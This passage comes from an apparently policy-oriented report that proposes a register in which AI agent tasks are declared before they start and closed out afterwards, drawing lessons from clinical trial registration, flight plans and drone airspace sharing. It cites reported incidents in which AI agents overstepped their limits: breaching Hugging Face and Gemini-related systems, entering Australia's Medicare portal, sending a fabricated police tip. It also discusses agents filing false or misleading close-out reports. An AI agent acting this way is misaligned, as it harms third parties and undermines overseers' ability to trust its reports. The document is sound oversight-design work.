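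TechRadar reports that in the other case, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models were told they were in an offline simulation. A declaration based on the same misunderstanding would have been wrong from the start, and an agent could have harmed real people while following it. A register should therefore record facts such as "offline" from a network test rather than from the person filling in the form.

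The companies that disclosed these incidents were sometimes slow to detect or confirm them. TechRadar says a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. A prompt close-out report with a list of outgoing messages could have revealed the police tip within a day, if somebody had checked the list.

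### How representative the published cases are

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of incidents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, about half of which involved an outside party. The article puts the true number of incidents at more than 80, based on its author's own tally.

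These counts can't be converted into rates without the total number of tasks, and they also depend on how hard companies look for incidents. Matias and Zhang write that, after the Hugging Face breach, other developers quickly identified similar incidents they had not previously discovered or disclosed. A company that investigates thoroughly and publishes everything can therefore look worse than one that does neither.

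At present, companies also decide how, when and what to report after such incidents, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). This may be changing. Hoefer reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has said AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that an official is designing a disclosure process. In Britain, a House of Commons committee listed the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten gaps in the country's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

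The published cases come mostly from large developers testing their own models. These companies keep detailed records, have staff who can investigate, and can be found when something goes wrong. Matias and Zhang are more worried about agents that run on freely available models. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that such models could power a computer worm, a program that spreads between devices. Somebody who released one would not file a truthful declaration or a close-out report, or put an identifier on its traffic. A register would therefore offer almost no protection against that worm, though it might have helped Australia get an earlier warning from OpenAI.

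## What older registers of planned activities achieved

Nobody has run a task register for AI agents, but people in other fields have long declared activities in advance and reported or closed them afterwards. Clinical trials come closest to the full cycle of registering and reporting, but by September 2019 sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of the trials whose results were due under US law. Pilots have a stronger reason to close their flight plans, because otherwise a search begins half an hour after they were due to land. Drone companies in Texas exchange their planned flights automatically and report thousands of deliveries in shared airspace without a conflict.

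### The duty to post trial results

Suppose a company tests a useless drug and measures twenty possible benefits. If each measurement has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, and the twenty are independent, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company could make the drug seem to work by publishing only the measurements that look good. Registration makes this easier to catch because the trial's *sponsor*, the organisation responsible for it, must state in a public, time-stamped register which outcomes it plans to measure before the trial starts.

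Like a task declaration, a clinical trial's register entry sets a standard before anyone knows the result. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 also requires sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial register, generally within a year of the "primary completion date", when the last participant has the final check for the main outcome. *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026) explains that this duty covers most trials of drugs and medical devices after the earliest phase. Sponsors must report the main and secondary outcomes, the flow of participants through the trial and any harmful events, whether or not the treatment worked.

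The government took ten years to put a detailed rule on the law's coverage into effect. Until then, sponsors and researchers disagreed about which trials had to report, so nobody could reliably measure compliance. A task register that left "task" undefined would have the same problem.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole register in September 2019. Of its 316,342 trials, they identified 4,209 that were due to report under the new rule:

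| Results on ClinicalTrials.gov | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Posted within a year | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Posted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not posted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The median time from completion to posting was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows. These figures leave out 666 trials whose sponsors had obtained more time, for example because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not yet approved the treatment. An operator might likewise have good commercial reasons to delay publishing a close-out report, and a register could allow the delay while still requiring the operator to file the report.

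The researchers could find overdue trials because sponsors had to enter a completion date. If a sponsor forgets to update the date, the registered date still applies legally. This rule would suit a task register because it would give operators a reason to record amendments. The register would also need to keep the old dates, because an operator could otherwise avoid being late by repeatedly postponing the completion date.

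### Why sponsors report late

The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for each unreported trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fine or other enforcement. The agency told them it aimed for voluntary compliance. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4%.

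DeVito and colleagues think the lack of enforcement probably explains the poor record. That is plausible, but their data cannot test it because no group of sponsors faced fines. The deadline alone seems to have had some effect, since postings rose steeply as trials approached their due date, especially among companies. But once overdue, company trials were more likely than others to stay unreported.

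In the study, after adjusting for other differences, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for sponsors such as universities. They were almost twelve times as high for the most experienced sponsors, those with the most registered trials, as for those with the fewest. Large AI companies would probably cope with a task register too, while small businesses and people running an agent at home would struggle.

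Some failures are administrative. National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) lists poor tracking of when trials close, weak coordination between sponsors and their contractors, and confusion about who must supply which data. For agents, software could fix much of this by calculating the due date and compiling most of the report. The declaration would still have to name one responsible party when several companies' agents share a task, because software could not determine who that should be.

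More recent figures are only a little better. In an internal count from 2026, the FDA found no posted results for 29.6% of the trials that were highly likely to be required to post them, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. DeVito and colleagues found 36.2% in 2019, but the two counts cover different sets of trials, so the real change is uncertain. On 30 March the FDA reminded more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about over 3,000 trials. It later sent formal noncompliance letters to some companies, most recently Duchesnay and Addex in October, according to Russo (2026) in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

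Sponsors that leave results out of a register sometimes publish them elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* traced 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017. The researchers found results in the register for only 46% of the trials, but they found results for 81% within five years of completion when they also searched journals and conference papers. A regulator would have to do similar searches if operators of AI agents reported to their customers but not to the register.

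The California study also found that only 64% of the trials had been registered before they began. A late declaration is much less useful, because whoever writes it may already know how the work is going. A task register could prevent late declarations more easily than a trial register can, by withholding the agent's credentials until the declaration is complete.

A law may improve reporting even if it is poorly enforced. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, in October 2020, about nine in ten of the universities' completed trials had no results on that site. US law covered only four of the trials with missing results, and no British or EU law required the universities to post the others there. The comparison with US sponsors is rough, since the universities may have published results elsewhere.

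Companies do much better at completing and reporting studies that the FDA asks for individually. When the FDA approves a drug, it often requires further studies of it, or the company commits to them. Companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published most of the results, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. Each company knows which study it must do and for whom, and it has an approved product to protect. Ordinary trial sponsors may have no product on the market and, until recently, had little reason to expect a letter from the FDA.

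Outsiders can also apply pressure if the register is public. Because the FDA does not publicly track compliance, the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that lists overdue trials, their sponsors and how many days late they are. Nobody could build such a site for a task register with confidential entries, which privacy would often require. The register's keeper could still publish how many close-out reports each large operator owed.

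### Outcomes that changed after registration

A report can arrive on time and still describe something other than the registered plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked for this in every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. One researcher listed the outcomes planned before each trial began, then searched the published article for them. A second researcher checked the list, and a senior academic repeated the work. They found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials.

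The articles left out 45% of the planned secondary outcomes and 20% of the primary ones, which are supposed to be the main test of a treatment. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors did not identify as new. Authors may change outcomes for good reasons, but the reporting guidelines that all five journals endorse require them to say so. The authors identified only 13.7% of the new outcomes as new.

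These were silent amendments. An agent would be doing the same if Anna asked it to book a trip and then read in its close-out report that it had "identified three excellent hotels". The statement might be true, and someone who read only the report might think the task had gone well.

The team did not assess whether the changes misled doctors, and a missing secondary outcome may not matter much. But an earlier review, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, covered eight studies of whether such changes affected how successful a trial appeared. In half the trials with changes, the switch favoured statistically significant results. The team's counts seem reliable, because it published all its working and readers' feedback exposed two errors among 756 discrepancies.

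The researchers then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, and *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the ones it accepted. The registry entries showed the discrepancies, but the journals had not checked the articles against them. A task register should show any discrepancy next to the close-out report, so that a correction does not depend on the operator or anyone else who accepted the report.

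Each comparison took between one and seven hours, partly because the plan and the article could describe the same outcome in different words. Software could check Anna's €900 limit instantly, but a person would still have to decide whether "identified three excellent hotels" fulfils "book a hotel". Wherever possible, task declarations should therefore state a completion test that software can check.

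### Closing a flight plan

In the continental US, pilots who navigate mainly by looking outside fly under *visual flight rules* and usually do not have to file a flight plan. *Chapter 5. Air Traffic Procedures*, part of the manual for pilots published by the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), still recommends filing one as "an excellent low-cost insurance policy". The pilot spends time filling in a form, and in return somebody will search if the aircraft does not arrive.

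The pilot files the route and expected times with Flight Service. The pilot must then activate the plan, usually by radio or online, or arrange for it to become active at an assumed departure time. After landing, the pilot must close the plan. Tower controllers do not automatically activate or close plans, because they do not know which visual flights have one.

If the pilot doesn't close the plan or report within 30 minutes of the expected arrival, a search begins. It starts with phone calls and widens in steps, which the FAA's *Section 4. Overdue Aircraft* sets out for its staff. For an aircraft due at 15:00, the latest times would be:

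| Time | If nobody has found the aircraft |
|---|---|
| 15:30 | Staff call the destination airport and the pilot's phone number, then the departure airport and other airports nearby |
| 16:00 | They send the flight plan to stations along the route and to the rescue coordination centre, and ask for information |
| 17:00 | They issue an alert and extend the enquiries to 50 miles on either side of the route |
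| 18:00 | They give the rescue centre an update with everything they have learned |

A flight plan does not rely on the pilot to report a problem, which is essential because a pilot who has crashed may be unable to. Silence after the declared time leads to a phone call the same afternoon, whereas a trial sponsor's silence could go unanswered for years. For an aircraft without a plan, the search starts only when a reliable source says that it is at least an hour late, so somebody must have been expecting it.

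A task register could respond to a missing report in similar steps. At the declared endpoint, the agent would lose its credentials. If no close-out report had arrived half an hour later, software would contact the operator, then the principal, and finally any counterparty with which the agent had left an order or booking open. Most alarms would probably come from agents that had finished but failed to report, just as some pilots land and forget to call. Starting with an automatic message would let operators resolve these false alarms with little effort.

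The weak point is that filing a flight plan does not by itself start the protection. If the pilot forgets to activate the plan, the system normally keeps it for two hours after the proposed departure time, and nobody searches. Agents could avoid this problem if issuing a credential activated the declaration.

Several of the FAA's smaller rules would also be useful for tasks:

- The FAA recommends a separate plan for each leg of a journey with stops. With one plan for the whole day, an accident on the first leg might go unnoticed until evening. A year-long task would likewise need checkpoints before its final endpoint.
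- Pilots should tell air traffic control if their cruising speed differs from the plan by 5% or 10 knots, whichever is greater. A similar threshold for agents would stop every trivial change from becoming an amendment.
- When an aircraft flying on instruments lands at an airport with a working control tower, the plan closes automatically. If an outside system can see that a task has ended, as a payment ledger can with a refund, the agent need not be the one to close it.
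- Some pilots must file a plan for national security reasons, but they can decline search and rescue cover. They still have to activate the plan, but nobody expects them to close it. A task register could also require a declaration for every task and a close-out only where somebody would act on its absence.

Pilots have a personal reason to file flight plans, since the search may save their lives. Operators would gain much less from a search for a lost agent. Anna would want to know that her agent had crashed before booking the hotel, but somebody who had abandoned an agent might not care. Closing a flight plan also shows only that the aircraft is safe, not what happened during the flight. A similar system for agents would therefore identify those that failed to report, but not those that sent a false report on time.

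### Declaring airspace for a drone

A delivery drone often flies where its operator cannot see it, so companies that share airspace need to know one another's plans. The standards organisation ASTM International sets out how the companies' software can exchange these plans in its *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548-21, 2021), where "UAS" stands for unmanned aircraft system.

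Before a flight, the operator's service provider creates an *operational intent*. This consists of one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time, that overlap or join to contain the flight. The blocks include a margin for wind, navigation errors and late departures. Like a good task declaration, the operational intent sets limits without prescribing every movement. It has one of five states:

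| State | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The provider has checked the plan against others nearby and found no forbidden overlap | Activated, nonconforming, contingent or ended |
| Activated | The operator is using the airspace | Nonconforming, contingent or ended |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its blocks, its position is missing for too long, or the operator tried to activate the plan early or late | Activated, contingent or ended |
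| Contingent | The drone can no longer keep to the plan | Ended only |
| Ended | The operator no longer needs the airspace | Nothing |

The provider can detect nonconformance by comparing the drone's reported position with the declared blocks of airspace. Receiving no position for a set time also counts as nonconformance, so a drone cannot appear compliant by going silent. The provider then adds blocks showing where the drone might go and alerts the providers of nearby flights, which can ask for the drone's current position. The plan can become active again if the drone returns to its declared airspace, but if the drone stays outside for too long, the plan becomes contingent and can only be ended.

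The Agent2Agent protocol has no comparable state for an agent that is still working but has left its scope. A register that added such a state could warn the airline as soon as Anna's agent held a third seat, instead of waiting for the task to fail. Copying the time limit would also be sensible. An agent could continue if it returned to its scope within a minute, but would otherwise need a new declaration.

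ASTM's standard covers the end of a flight much less fully. When an operational intent ends, the provider must delete it from the shared system. Providers do not exchange details of ended flights, and the standard includes no close-out report. Deletion makes sense for avoiding collisions, because a finished flight no longer occupies airspace, but a task register that deleted its records could not trace harm that appeared later. The FAA's *UFT Final Report* describes a field trial in which the FAA and its partners tested letting authorised users query historical data, which would be closer to what a task register needs.

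Providers track performance over many flights and notify operators whose drones repeatedly leave their declared airspace, since the blocks of airspace they declared may be too small or the drones may perform worse than expected. For agents, this would mean looking for operators whose declarations were often wrong, even if no single departure was serious.

### Sharing plans without a central database

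No single database holds all the drone plans. Suppose company A wants to fly near company B. A's provider asks a *discovery service* which other providers have plans in the area. The service stores only each plan's approximate location and its provider's contact details. A's provider then gets the exact blocks directly from B's provider and looks for a route that avoids them. Version numbers ensure that A's provider is using the latest plans. Several synchronised copies of the service run at once, so the exchange continues if one fails.

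This design would help with the privacy problem in task registration. The travel company could keep Anna's declaration, including her €900 budget, on its own system, and a shared index would show only that a task existed and whom to ask about it. But drone plans are easy to search because every flight has a location. An index of agent tasks might use the counterparty's name instead, so that an airline could find the tasks that involved it. That would work poorly for an open-ended task whose operator could not list the counterparties in advance.

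Every provider must apply the same rules, or one careless company could undermine the system. InterUSS, an open-source project, supplies automatic tests of whether they do. One test tries to create a plan that is already nonconforming and checks that the discovery service refuses it. According to CANSO's *2024 uncrewed operations have arrived*, an article from the air traffic control industry's association, authorities can use the tests to admit new providers and to monitor them continuously. Trial registers have no equivalent check on whether a trial's published article matches its registered plan, which is one reason COMPare's work took so long.

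Results from a real deployment are encouraging but limited. The delivery companies Flytrex and Wing began sharing airspace near Dallas in this way in May 2025. *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) reports, from Flytrex's figures, that the two companies made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping areas in January and February 2026 without a conflict. Both companies flew on 30 of the 31 active days, and 17 operators and service providers belonged to the wider programme.

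In ASTM's standard, a conflict is an overlap between two *plans* in space and time. If Flytrex used the word in this sense, zero conflicts means that the software kept the plans from overlapping, but doesn't show whether the drones followed them. The FAA's *UTM Key Site Operational Evaluation* was planned to start by monitoring overall conformance, without live alerts to other operators when a drone strayed from its plan. The Dallas figures are therefore stronger evidence for exchanging declared plans automatically than for automatically detecting departures from them.

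Drone operators have good reasons to file their plans. Filing protects their own aircraft, software does it for them, and exchanging plans has been part of getting permission to fly. The FAA authorised Wing and another company, Zipline, to fly beyond their pilots' sight in shared airspace while using these services to keep their drones apart. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that a general US rule for such flights has been under regulatory review since 10 July 2026, and that the FAA has until 7 December to issue it. The successful use in Texas therefore came from authorised companies that chose to take part, rather than from a requirement on all drone operators.

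The system also discourages operators from declaring too much. A larger block of airspace is more likely to overlap with another operator's plan, and the provider may then have to change the block. By contrast, an operator that declares a very wide scope for an AI agent usually doesn't interfere with anyone else. The drone safeguard is incomplete because, where the rules forbid overlaps between flights of equal priority, the first plan takes precedence, so a company could reserve more airspace than it needs and keep later flights out. The 2021 standard has no fairness requirements, but ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management* lists fairness, priority and negotiation among the topics for the next version.

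### What does not carry over to AI agents

Trials and flights are easy to count because a trial has a written protocol and a flight begins with take-off and ends with landing. Agent tasks are harder to count, since a request like "Handle my travel" could be one task or fifty. There are also far more of them than there are trials. ClinicalTrials.gov held 316,342 trials in 2019, while the study of GitHub Copilot used 13 million sessions from a single month. A system in which experts spend hours on each entry could check only a tiny sample of agent tasks.

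Physical limits make drone declarations unusually easy to enforce. Software can calculate whether a point lies inside a block of airspace, and the drone will land or fall when its battery runs out. A spending limit on an agent is almost as clear, but software can't calculate compliance with "contact only suitable hotels" in the same way. An agent can also keep working for as long as somebody pays for the computing.

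Sponsors, pilots and delivery companies are also easier to hold responsible than people who run AI agents. They usually need an authority's approval for some part of their work, so the authority knows who they are and can refuse permission next time. Anyone can run an AI agent on a laptop without approval. Counterparties could create some of the same pressure by refusing to deal with agents that have no open task entry.

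Drones that do not take part remain a danger even in a well-run system. ASTM estimates that coordinating plans makes midair collisions about 100 to 1,000 times less likely, but the benefit depends heavily on how many operators participate and how often drones stray from their plans. A pilot may see an unregistered drone and avoid it, but a website may be unable to tell an unregistered agent from a human customer.

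## Estimates of the load, and tasks shared by many parties

Computers could easily store a record of every task AI agents carry out, but people could not check every record. Suppose agents carried out 20 million tasks a day, and software caught 99% of those that went out of scope but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. People would have to review about 202,000 alerts a day, and only about 1% of them would be real. Registering only the most consequential tasks would make the reviewing manageable. A register would still need rules for tasks that involve several companies or dozens of subagents, and for agents whose operators do not want to file.

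### How many tasks there are

Public figures mostly count web traffic or users, not tasks. Many of the traffic figures come from Cloudflare, whose network serves more than 20% of the web. Cloudflare reports that daily requests from AI agents on its network grew by more than 1,700% in a year. In June 2026, bots made 57.4% of the requests for web pages in its data, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026). Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, expects automated traffic to reach a thousand times human traffic, possibly within five years. Cloudflare's figures describe only its own network, as The News International's *Cloudflare hits 10m developers, up from 7.4m* points out.

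The number of requests is a poor guide to the number of tasks. Most AI traffic comes from crawlers and scrapers, which collect pages for uses such as training AI models. Agents that used websites the way a person does made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, according to figures from the security company Human Security in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. DataDome, another security company, counted nearly 25 billion requests from what it calls AI agents in the third quarter of 2026, but two of Meta's crawlers made half of them. "Agentic browsers", which operate websites for a user, made 58.2 million requests in September, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). That was almost five times as many as in August, but less than 1% of an average month's total. One task can also take many requests. Anna's agent, for example,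 might load 300 pages to book a single trip.

User numbers are a better starting point. By 30 September more than 35 million people a week used Codex and ChatGPT Work, the two OpenAI products for delegated tasks, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). On 21 July the two products had 10 million users, according to 鲍, in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*. If each of the 35 million gave an agent four tasks a week, these products alone would handle 20 million tasks a day:

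35,000,000 × 4 ÷ 7 = 20,000,000

Four tasks a week is a guess, and it may be too low. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that more than 60% of Codex users ran several tasks at once at some point in the day. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% managed at least three agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the heaviest 1% of daily users inside the company regularly ran over 60 hours of agent work in a day by using agents in parallel. The estimate also leaves out other companies' agents.

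The number could grow a lot. Cloudflare's *Welcome to Agents Week* (2026) estimates that if each of the more than 100 million knowledge workers in the US had an assistant that was active about 15% of the time, there would be 24 million simultaneous sessions, although 15% of 100 million is only 15 million. Even with 15 million sessions, if each were a separate half-hour task and the working day lasted eight hours, these workers would start 240 million tasks a day.

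### Alerts and the people who review them

Twenty million tasks a day, each with a declaration and a close-out report, would produce 40 million records, or about 460 a second. At 10 kilobytes per record, that is 400 gigabytes a day, which a large company could easily store. Companies already run automatic checks on this scale. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, by Lee and Elmore, reports that a Cloudflare product that looks for signs of automation in website visitors' behavior made 206 million assessments in 24 hours.

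The difficulty starts when a person has to decide whether an alert is real. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 tasks goes out of scope. Of the 20 million daily tasks, 2,000 would be out of scope and 19,998,000 would not:

- Real alerts: 2,000 × 0.99 = 1,980
- False alerts: 19,998,000 × 0.01 = 199,980

At 15 minutes each, these 201,960 alerts would take about 6,300 reviewers working eight-hour days. Each reviewer would check 32 alerts a day and find a real one about every three days. Many reviewers would probably start dismissing alerts without reading them carefully.

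The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In every row of this table, the software catches 99% of the tasks that go out of scope:

| Scenario | Tasks a day | Out of scope | Other tasks wrongly flagged | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 201,960 | 1% | 6,311 |
| Every task, with a better check | 20,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 21,978 | 9% | 687 |
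| Every task, with more departures | 20,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 1% | 396,000 | 50% | 12,375 |
| Consequential tasks only | 200,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 2,196 | 9% | 69 |

The 1-in-10,000 rate is realistic only if it leaves out minor departures. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, developers objected about eight times per 100 sessions that an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Most of these departures did little damage, and a register that raised an alert for each one would need far more reviewers.

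The 1% false-alarm rate may also be optimistic. In Sun and colleagues' test, GLM-5.3 had a false-alarm rate of 16%. At that rate, 20 million tasks would produce about 3.2 million false alerts a day and require roughly 100,000 reviewers. But that test involved judging which decisions mattered to a user. Limits that software can check exactly, such as amounts and dates, should produce far fewer false alarms.

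### Registering fewer tasks

Registering only 200,000 consequential tasks would reduce the staff needed from about 6,300 to 69, even if those tasks went out of scope ten times as often. Hadfield and colleagues suggest a similar threshold for identifying agents. A person needs identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. An agent might likewise need it to open accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials.

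DataDome's data give a rough indication of how many tasks a broad threshold might include. In a sample of requests from Muse, Meta's personal agent, 8.9% reached sensitive pages, such as logins, payments and forms. If that share held for all of Muse's traffic, Muse would have made about 216,000 such requests a day on DataDome's network in its first 12 days of full availability. Most of these requests went to forms, which could be anything from a loan application to a newsletter sign-up, so a sensible threshold would have to be narrower than "sensitive page".

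A register with a threshold omits every task below it. In this example, 1,800 of the 2,000 daily departures would be in unregistered tasks. Operators could also stay below the threshold by splitting one €10,000 purchase into twenty of €500, unless somebody added up related tasks.

A task's importance may not be clear at the start, either. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was only looking up statistics, so a threshold based on the goal would have exempted it. A safer rule would require any agent to pause and make a declaration when it tries to do something consequential, such as making a large payment or writing files to somebody else's server. This would work for payments, because the payment company can refuse them, but a server that an agent has broken into would not check for a declaration.

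A second way to reduce the load is to accept one declaration for a class of similar tasks. Marta could declare that support agents may refund duplicate hotel charges of up to €300 each during May, with a total limit of €50,000. At the end of the month, the travel company would report the number of completed, failed and open refunds. This might replace 500 declarations and 500 reports with one of each.

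However, the class declaration would not show whether Anna was owed a refund, so the company would have to keep its own record of each refund for an auditor to check later. Classes may also become too broad to be informative, as "customer service" would be. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear describe this problem among web crawlers in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. More than a third of crawler activity on Cloudflare's network comes from bots with mixed purposes, such as search and AI training, so website owners cannot tell why a bot is requesting a page.

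Auditors could also check a random sample instead of every task. If 5% of a company's close-out reports are false, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). At 15 minutes per report, checking the sample would take 15 hours. But if only 1 report in 1,000 is false, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Samples can therefore reveal a company that often files false reports, but they will probably miss a single disastrous task.

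Sampling fits what companies told UK regulators. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from a forum of four of those regulators, reports that industry respondents found it difficult in practice to monitor every step when several agents make decisions together. They preferred oversight that focuses on outputs and outcomes and is proportionate to the risk. Auditors would still need the logs as well as the results, because an audit of outcomes alone could miss an agent that got the right answer by breaking into a database.

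### How delegation multiplies the records

Delegation could undo much of the saving from a threshold. Suppose Anna's agent starts five subagents, each of them starts five more, and each of those starts another five. If every agent's work needs its own entry, one task becomes 156:

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156

If all 200,000 consequential tasks branched like this, the register would have 31.2 million entries a day. Software that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about 312,000 false alerts a day, more than in the example with 20 million undivided tasks.

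It would be better to have one declaration for the whole task, list the subagents under it and raise alerts at the task level. This would also catch departures that checks on single agents miss, such as forty subagents each holding one seat. The logs would still be long, but people would need to read them only after an alert or during an audit.

The subagents would have to share their limits. If the 125 agents at the lowest level each inherited Anna's €900 budget, they could spend €112,500 between them. Her agent should therefore divide its budget so that the parts never total more than €900. This can slow the work, since €300 set aside for a subagent looking at hotels can't be spent on a flight until that subagent finishes or returns the money.

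Somebody also has to decide which agents may join. Moussa, Akhavain and Pioli (2026), in *Task discovery in agentic networks*, warn that when agents recruit others as they go, the person who set the task has to approve a chain of requests. They propose that the person post a "task card" describing the job. The card resembles a task declaration, but its purpose is to find agents. Agents can form a team before applying, so the person can see the whole team before work begins. However, agents often discover what help they need only after they have started. Anna could instead approve general limits, such as "no more than twenty subagents, all run by the travel company".

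The rules should not discourage delegation altogether, since subagents made reviews more thorough in the OverclaimBench experiment. Requiring a separate filing for each subagent would give companies a reason to use a single agent even when several would do better work.

### Copied and merged agents

Copies of an agent raise similar problems. Chan and colleagues define an agent *instance* as one running version of an agent for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. A travel company could therefore run thousands of instances of the same agent, each with a different customer and task.

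If an instance copies itself to work faster on Anna's trip, the copy should use the same task number and share the same budget. A copy that starts work for another customer needs a new declaration and should not keep Anna's card details. Merging is harder to handle, because if Anna's agent merges with one working for another customer, the result may have both customers' data and permissions. The safest rule would be to end both sets of permissions and require a new declaration for the merged agent. That would interrupt the work, but combining the permissions could let the agent use one customer's data for the other's task.

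Hadfield and colleagues say that a system for identifying agents should track their "genealogy" and authorisations as they split, copy and merge. In a task register, such a family tree would show who passed Anna's instructions to whom. It might also reveal how a company organises its agents, which competitors would like to know, so the company should keep the tree and show it only to investigators.

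### Who should file

Up to five kinds of organisation or person may take part in a task, and each has different information:

| Party | In Anna's case | What it knows | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Anna | What she asked for | Approve the declaration and amendments |
| Operator | Travel company | The agent's permissions, subagents and log | File the declaration and close-out report |
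| Model developer | The AI company behind the model | Which version of the model ran, and its known faults | Provide information about the model |
| Tool provider | Payment company | Which payments went through | Supply evidence for the report |
| Counterparty | Airline | What the agent booked | Confirm the booking or report a problem |

The operator seems best placed to file because it issues the agent's credentials and can shut it down. Airlines would often lack the necessary information. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that websites can detect the intermediaries through which agents act, but not the user. The model developer may also lack the information, especially if the travel company runs an open-weight model on its own computers. When developers run agents themselves, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, they are operators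 and should file.

When several operators share a task, each could file for its own part and link to the original declaration. If the travel company's agent asks the hotel's agent to change a booking, the hotel would record what its own agent did. This would help with two problems that DRCF's paper identifies: it may be unclear which organisation is responsible for data that agents combine without human involvement, and consumers may not know where to complain. Naming an organisation for each part would give Anna a place to start her complaint.

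Whoever files a declaration should not become liable for harm just by filing it. Chan and colleagues point out that responsibility for an agent's actions might fall partly on the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both. An insurance company could also take on some of it. If filing made a company liable for everything, each company would try to make another one file.

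The register also needs a definition of when a task starts. Lee and Elmore describe shopping sessions in which a person browses and then hands the checkout to an agent. If Anna chooses the flight herself and lets an agent pay, the task should begin when the agent gets permission to act. Otherwise she would need a declaration just to look at flights.

### Small operators and filing by platforms

Approving a declaration might take two minutes. At that rate, approving 20 million tasks a day would take about 667,000 hours, or the full working time of 83,000 people. Operators and users would spend this time, and it is far more than the reviewers' time. A travel company with three employees and 200 bookings a day would spend nearly seven hours a day on approvals.

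The company that provides the agent software could do most of this automatically. OpenAI's "dots", for example, are always-on personal agents. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that the ChatGPT app already lists each dot's current tasks and that users confirm every payment made through its wallet. A platform with this information could prepare a declaration and ask the user to correct it only if something looked wrong.

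If platforms did the filing, large AI companies would get even more information about their customers, and small companies would find it harder to switch to a competitor. A platform might also prefer reports that make its agents look successful. The register should therefore let operators file directly or move their records to another platform, and auditors should compare a sample of the platform's reports with independent evidence. People who run open-weight models on their own computers may have no platform to file for them, so they would need a free form and software to fill it in.

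A single person's agent can cause as much damage as a large company's, so exempting small tasks would be safer than exempting all small operators, though less simple. This would still help small operators, but they may also need support, since the clinical trial sponsors with the most trials were much more likely to report on time.

### Tasks that cross borders

Suppose Anna lives in Estonia, the travel company is in Canada, the model developer is in the US and the airline is in Portugal. If all four countries required a declaration, one trip would need four filings, possibly with different definitions of a task. An alternative is to file once, in the operator's country, and have the other countries accept that task number in their registers.

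Operators could then choose a country with weak rules, as some shipowners do when they register their ships. Airlines and banks could discourage this by refusing task numbers from registers that don't answer queries or investigate complaints. But they might also refuse honest operators from countries that cannot afford a good register. The airline's country could accept those operators' filings instead.

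Linked registers would also have to exchange information without each one copying everything. Moussa and colleagues warn that registers of agents become more expensive as the number of agents grows, because copying entries to different regions takes storage and bandwidth, and the copies have to be kept consistent. A shared index like the one that drone providers use would avoid much of this copying, but a query could fail whenever the register with the details was offline. A bank that has to decide within seconds whether to accept a payment needs a rule for when a query fails, such as allowing payments under €100.

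### Privacy, trade secrets and security

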